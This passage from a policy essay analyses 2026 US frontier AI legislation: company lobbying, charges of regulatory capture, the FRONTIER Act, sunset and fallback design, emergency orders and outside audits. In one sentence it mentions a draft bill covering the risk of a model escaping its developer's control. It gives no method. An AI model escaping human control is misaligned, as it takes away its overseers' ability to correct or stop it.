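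Outside testing narrows the gap if the testers have enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers release them anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Under that rule, a company could benefit from a small CAISI budget even if the statute stayed the same.

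The government also uses the companies' models. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An agency that relies on a model has a reason to oppose a rule that might take it out of service. Congress gave way to the railroads in 2015 for a similar reason, after they threatened to stop trains that farmers and water utilities needed. But the railroads had few substitutes, and a single AI company could not make the same threat as easily while the government had other suppliers, unless a rule stopped all of them at once.

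### What the companies asked for

The leaders of four companies publicly called for some kind of limit in the days around November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. The table lists those statements, as VandeHei and Allen report them, alongside the political spending of others.

| Company or investors | What they asked for or paid for in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory risk assessments and audits, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block training or releases |
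| OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold |
| Google DeepMind | A global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI |
| Microsoft | Regulation, in general terms |
| Meta | The election of AI-friendly state officials, with $65 million set aside |
| Andreessen Horowitz's founders | Light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws |

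It is hard to predict what even a single company, such as OpenAI, would have its lobbyists ask for at a renewal. Brockman and Altman signed OpenAI's memo on limits while Brockman was helping to fund Leading the Future. The two positions can be compatible, since someone might want strict limits on superintelligence and few rules on anything else.

Anthropic also asked for less in private than in public. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill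 would also have preempted some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft still anchors negotiations. The bargaining example supports his point, since the side that wrote the bill did better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the bill.

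### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Six weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a frontier AI law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

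David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His argument, as with the lower computing threshold, is that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't.

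A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and evaluators cost $25 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on them, and a company with $500 million would spend 5 percent. Whether small companies would have to pay depends on the law's thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed assessors only for the very largest developers, which would spare nearly all the small companies Sacks has in mind.

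By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the charge is premature, because Congress hasn't adopted the plan and so policy hasn't moved toward anyone's interest. The evidence of motive is mixed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay. Investors evidently didn't expect it to hurt the company much, though one morning's price is weak evidence. On the other hand, Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days, so the proposed law would restrict it far more than its own policy does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

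Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, he runs the company that is currently winning the race. Karpf questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself.

### Stricter rules as a weapon against rivals

A renewal would give established companies a chance to do what Sacks fears. Having already paid for audits and compliance staff, they could ask Congress to lower the revenue threshold so that newer competitors had to pay for them too. They could also ask Congress to write their own methods into the statute. Anthropic, for example, already works with embedded evaluators, so a rule requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a company that had never used them.

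These changes would strengthen the law under the definition used here, and they might also make the public safer. Safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Legislators would need to ask whether a new duty depends on how dangerous a model is or only on how large its developer is.

A split industry can also help preserve a safety rule. In the earlier example, a rule at 7 was about to expire with a fallback of 0, and the industry side's ideal was 2. Suppose the largest companies now want 5 because they have already paid to comply, and Congress needs only their consent. They would accept anything up to 10, so if the safety side wrote the bill, it could keep the rule at 7. If the companies wrote it, the result would be 5 instead of 2. Smaller companies that preferred a lapse could still look for one senator to object, as Rand Paul did with the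 chemical-plant program.

### Who would push back

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, although its importance had grown more than any other issue's. In November voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but opposition to a nearby data center is weak evidence of how closely people would follow a bill on audit rules.

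Some employees put pressure on their own companies. VandeHei and Allen describe Axios reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their employers' most powerful internal models can't be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei writes that competitors have copied safety practices after recruits told them why they had chosen Anthropic. Employees who are hard to replace therefore have some influence, even though the FRONTIER Act left out whistleblower protections.

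States can resist too. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticized AI money while running for the state senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Congress is harder to predict. Democrats won control of both chambers (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but President Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. Lawmakers had also grown tired of AI executives by October (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*), which limits what the companies can get, even when Anthropic and OpenAI ask for stricter rules. Eleven weeks after the chief executives first called for a slower pace in September, Congress had passed no new law. The companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House, and they could cite that accord at a renewal as a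 reason to let the legal duties lapse.

### How well the theory fits AI

Olson's account of small groups fits the AI companies, because roughly five laboratories develop frontier models and each has a great deal at stake. They probably also have a larger information advantage than drug or aircraft makers, whose products change more slowly.

The theory also assumes that companies want much the same thing and that few people organize against them. Neither was true in 2026, when the companies funded opposing candidates and supporters of safety rules had tens of millions of dollars to spend. Stigler's version, in which established companies seek regulation that burdens their rivals, may fit some of them better, but Meta and the investors behind Leading the Future aren't asking for such regulation.

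The safety side's money is less secure than it looks, because much of it comes from one of the companies the law would regulate. Unlike the families of the Colgan Air victims, Anthropic has business interests that could change between renewals, and it now has public shareholders. Public First Action has also received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google and other companies, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But it doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't tell how well it would manage without Anthropic.

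The two networks are also closer on policy than their campaigns suggest. The same article reports that both accept some guardrails and aren't complete opposites even on preemption. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws, which is part of what Leading the Future wants. A renewal that kept the preemption and trimmed the federal duties could bring the two networks together, leaving the law's defenders with much less money than they had in 2026.

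## How can AI rules be revised on schedule without losing protection?

Legislators can set a date for revising an AI law without making the law end on that date. Their most important choice is what companies must do if the date passes without an agreement. The old law could expire or continue unchanged, state laws could apply instead, or a stricter federal rule could start automatically.

### Four fallbacks

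In the earlier bargaining example, the safety side wants a strictness of 7 out of 10 and the industry side wants 2. Each side accepts any offer that is at least as close to its ideal as the fallback is. Suppose a federal rule is set at 7, and state laws alone would provide a 5, since California and New York, for instance, don't require outside audits.

| If the legislature does nothing | Fallback | Safety side accepts | Industry side accepts | Result if safety side writes | Result if industry side writes |
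|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law expires | 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 2 |
| State laws take over | 5 | 5 to 9 | 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The current rule continues | 7 | 7 only | 0 to 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A stricter federal rule starts | 10 | 4 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 7 | 4 |

A harsher fallback can lead to a weaker rule. A rule of 10 might ban every new frontier model, including ones that could help doctors or find software flaws, and the safety side would accept a rule as weak as 4 to avoid that. So if the industry side writes the bill, raising the fallback from 7 to 10 lowers the rule it can get from 7 to 4. The harsh fallback does no harm if the safety side writes the bill, but people drafting a law in 2027 can't know who will write the renewal in 2030.

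Legislators may also refuse to let a harsh fallback take effect. Kysar describes two laws that threatened automatic budget cuts to make Congress reduce the deficit. The cuts in the 1985 law were so severe that lawmakers used accounting tricks, moved the targets and eventually abandoned the law. The 2011 law threatened $1.2 trillion in cuts, but Congress missed its deadline anyway, and the cuts began in March 2013 and came to be treated as normal. Kysar doubts that anyone can choose the right severity in advance. If an AI law threatened to ban new models, legislators would probably evade it and then abandon it, as they did with the 1985 law.

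The state-law result may be too low, because national companies dislike complying with several different laws. If this makes the fallback 2 points worse for the industry side, it will accept anything up to 7. The result is then 7 if the safety side writes the bill, and still 5 if the industry side does. But this depends on states having laws ready. If states expect Congress to keep blocking their laws, they may never write any, and the fallback would be closer to 0.

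Continuing the current rule fully preserves a protection level of 7, but it also preserves an outdated rule. Suppose more efficient training lets so many dangerous models fall outside the rule that its unchanged text now provides only a 4. The fallback is then 4, so the industry side accepts nothing stricter, and its allies can block every repair. A permanent law therefore needs a way to change without a new deal in the legislature.

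### Letting an agency update the details

The Controlled Substances Act, the main federal law on illegal drugs, has no expiry date, but its coverage can change without a vote in Congress. It places drugs in categories with different restrictions, and officials can add or remove a drug by applying standards in the statute, such as whether the drug has an accepted medical use. If they do nothing, the existing restrictions stay in force.

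An AI law could make its duties permanent and have an agency update the definitions and the computing threshold. One objection is that companies would lobby the agency instead and could capture it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay on the June draft of the Great American AI Act, Bullock (2026) notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock still thinks the powers are worth creating, because a later administration, or this one after a scare, could use them.

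The limits Congress sets on the power to revise rules matter as much as who holds that power. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set thresholds that cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but the department could only raise those thresholds. A better law would let the agency move the threshold both ways within a fixed range, say from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and require it to publish its reasons.

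The bill partly addresses weak enforcement by giving a role to state attorneys general, who could opt in to receive companies' reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation. This would help if the department neglected a clear violation, but not if it had set the threshold too high, because the states could enforce only the federal rules as written.

Kysar prefers laws that adjust by formula, which leaves less to lobby over. A statute could, for example, halve its computing threshold every year. In the earlier example, a model with a dangerous ability took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train when the law passed and 0.75 × 10²⁶ two years later. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ would have fallen to 0.25 × 10²⁶ by then, so the law would still cover the model.

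The formula is hard to choose in advance. If training efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the threshold would soon cover weak models from small companies. Congress can also override a formula it dislikes. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, once used a formula to adjust doctors' pay automatically. Congress overrode the adjustment more often than not and repealed the formula in 2015.

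### A review that leads to a vote

Some changes are too big for an agency to make, such as basing the rules on what models can do instead of on computing power. For changes like these, a law could have independent reviewers propose a revision and require the legislature to vote on it by a set date. If the legislature rejected the revision, the existing law would continue.

Congress has used versions of this. Under a 1990 law on closing military bases, an independent commission drew up a list of closures. Congress could reject the whole list but couldn't amend it, and if it did nothing, the closures went ahead. The Trade Act of 1974 set deadlines for votes on certain trade agreements and also banned amendments. For safety rules, banning amendments keeps riders out. A company that wanted a narrower audit duty would have to persuade the reviewers, who would have to publish their reasons, instead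 of getting a paragraph added to a long bill.

Legislators can still ignore good advice. In 2023 RAND recommended letting the ban on safety rules for space passengers expire, and Congress extended it anyway. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on the market for licensed assessors and recommend ways to keep them independent of the AI industry, but nobody would have to vote on the recommendations. A required vote makes recommendations harder to ignore quietly, but if the rule has slipped to a 4, the industry's allies can vote no.

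The base-closure method would be harder to block because the reviewers' proposal would take effect unless Congress rejected it. But it would give unelected reviewers a lot of power. They could weaken the rule as easily as strengthen it, so companies would have good reason to fight over appointments.

Even a required vote may not happen. Kysar notes that each chamber of Congress can change or waive its own procedures, including ones written into statutes. In 2008 the House did this to suspend the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia.

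### Separate clocks for money and preemption

Drug companies renegotiate with the FDA every five years, partly because the agency's authority to collect their fees expires. Permanent fees avoid this. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 lets the FDA collect fees from tobacco companies indefinitely, so the agency doesn't need a renewal bill to keep regulating them.

Permanent funding has its own problems. The tobacco law fixed the total at $712 million a year from 2019 on, so inflation steadily reduces what it can buy. An agency with guaranteed funding also has less reason to answer to Congress, and congressional oversight is much of what Adler and Walker want from regular renewals.

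The FRONTIER Act would also create fees without an expiry date, but they would cover only the cost of registering large developers. Licensing assessors and reviewing incident reports would still depend on Congress's annual funding, so a hostile committee could weaken the law without amending it.

Congress can also put an expiry date on preemption alone, as it once did for credit reporting. A 1996 law barred states from regulating several parts of that business until January 1, 2004, while the federal duties on credit bureaus had no end date. Lenders and credit bureaus wanted to keep the ban, and in December 2003 Congress made it permanent in a law that also gave people free yearly credit reports and new protections against identity theft. This is close to the trade predicted in the bargaining example for an expiring exemption, but because the ban is now permanent, the public can't use its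 expiry to bargain again.

An expiration date on preemption is most useful when the federal rule is weak. Suppose permanent federal duties provide a protection level of only 5, and state laws would raise it to 8 without preemption. If preemption is permanent, the industry side can keep protection at 5 by refusing every change. If preemption expires, protection rises to 8 unless Congress passes a new bill. The resulting bill sets protection at 7 if the safety side writes it, or 6 if the industry side does.

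Congress passes AI laws much less readily than states do, so Bullock fears that an inadequate 2026 framework could remain in place indefinitely. Even the June draft's three-year preemption would block state laws that legislatures might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. The FRONTIER Act blocks fewer kinds of state law but has no end date, so mistakes in the areas it does cover are harder to correct. Companies can reasonably object that an expiry date makes planning difficult. Congress might also keep extending the preemption without asking for anything in return, as it did several times with the internet tax ban.

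If some duties must expire, a longer cycle means fewer chances for a lapse. Over twelve years, a three-year cycle has four deadlines and a six-year cycle has two. If each deadline carried a 10 percent chance of a lapse, the chance of at least one would be about 34 percent with the shorter cycle and 19 percent with the longer. But a longer cycle may also delay the repair of a bad rule.

Legislators can also stagger the dates, as Texas does by reviewing different state agencies in different sessions, which spreads out the work. For an AI law, it would also be safer for the public if the provisions that companies value expired first. The June draft would have extended the liability protections for companies that share cyber threat information through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Its safety duties would have ended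 after three years. If Congress had passed it in 2027, the companies would have gone into the 2030 renewal with those protections secure for another five years.

### Emergency orders that lapse

Expiration dates work better for single government orders than for whole laws. For example, if the commerce secretary let one of the FRONTIER Act's 90-day emergency orders against a model expire, the company would still have its ordinary duties.

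The company would have several chances to object. The secretary would normally have to give it notice and time to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The company would then have ten days to request a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The company could also challenge a final order in federal court.

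The secretary could run out of time to issue a final order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could issue a final order only while it was in force. If the company requested a hearing on day 10 and the secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would be left. If the secretary didn't issue a final order in that time, the company could use the model again, and the secretary couldn't issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

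A lapse would be especially serious because the bill would make these orders the government's only legal way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors had a reason to want one clear procedure. Bullock writes that on June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock criticizes the lack of due process and the reliance on powers not designed for AI.

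An official can also keep renewing a short order. The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department keep power plants running in an emergency. Orders that may conflict with environmental law must expire within 90 days, but the department can renew them, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). In November 2026 the department issued its seventh order for one Michigan coal plant, as Walton reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* (2026). Seven orders of about 90 days each cover nearly 21 months. The plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million to keep it open.

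Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had thrown out a previous order for the plant. The court found that the Department of Energy's broad definition of an emergency would lead to frequent interventions that Congress had not authorized, according to *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026). The department says the orders are necessary for a reliable electricity supply. It said in its notice of an earlier renewal, *Energy Secretary Prevents Closure of Coal Plant That Provided Essential Power* (2026), that the plant had helped during a winter storm.

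The FRONTIER Act partly protects against renewal by habit, because each renewal would need a new finding and companies could challenge it in court. But the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. Congress could require its own approval after a year, but then one chamber could release a dangerous model by doing nothing. Requiring a new outside technical assessment before each renewal would be safer. The bill requires a technical assessment only if the secretary has already published methods for making one, and the department could do the assessment itself.

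### Designing an audit duty

A law requiring outside audits of frontier developers could combine these tools:

| Part of the law | Who can change it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an outside audit | Congress | Continues |
| Audit standards and coverage thresholds | An agency, within limits in the statute | Continue |
| The overall approach | Congress, in a scheduled vote on an independent proposal | Continues |
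| Fees that pay for oversight | Congress | Continue and rise with inflation |
| Preemption of state audit laws | Congress | Ends on a set date |
| An emergency order against one model | The commerce secretary | Ends after 90 days |

Under this design, the audits would continue even after a missed deadline. If the preemption lapsed, state audit laws would apply again alongside the federal duty. That would pressure companies to negotiate, though perhaps less than it first appears. Bullock doubts that Illinois can run its technical audit program well, partly because its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules.

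Auditors may still try to please the companies that pay them. Bullock expects this under the Illinois law, because auditors who make less trouble will attract more clients. The FRONTIER Act would ban financial interests between companies and their compliance auditors, as well as payments that depend on the result. The largest developers would also need a licensed assessor, who could lose the license if new technology made their methods obsolete. But the bill would protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, so holding them accountable would depend largely on the department's willingness to revoke licenses.

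The FRONTIER Act's ordinary yearly audit can also test the wrong thing, because it measures a company only against its own safety framework. Bullock says xAI meets California's requirements with a framework that describes its precautions only in brief, general terms. A company could easily pass an audit against such a framework. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements for frameworks would help if the department kept them strict.

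The company might also ignore what the assessor finds. Under the bill, the largest developers would have 14 days to tell the assessor how they planned to respond to an assessment, and the assessor would have a week to judge whether the plan was adequate. The bill lists fines for failing to hire an assessor, give access or file reports, but not for rejecting the assessor's recommendations. The department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and companies would probably challenge strict rules in court. Congress could settle this by putting the duty to fix serious problems in the statute.

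None of these designs would protect the audits from a rider. Congress could attach one to any annual defense bill, so supporters of the audits would still need someone in Washington to read each bill.
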